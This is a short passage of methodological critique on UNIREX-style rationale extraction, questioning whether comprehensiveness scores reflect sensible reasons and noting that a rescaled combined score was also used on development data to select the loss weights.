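Rationales that favoured the words annotators had left out scored as well on comprehensiveness as the gold rationales, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Their sufficiency scores did differ (0.357 against 0.249). So a good comprehensiveness score after this kind of training may reflect what the classifier has learned to depend on, but it doesn't mean that the words are sensible reasons for the label. Integrated gradients did best on both measures, presumably because they start from words the classifier already uses.

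The 9.2% lead is hard to translate into a practical benefit. The combined score rescales each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, so adding or removing a method can change every method's score. The researchers also used this score on development data to choose the loss weights. The score includes agreement with gold rationales, so even the version that trains without them relied on some annotation. A user without annotations could choose the weights by faithfulness and accuracy alone, but *UNIREX* doesn't report how well that works.
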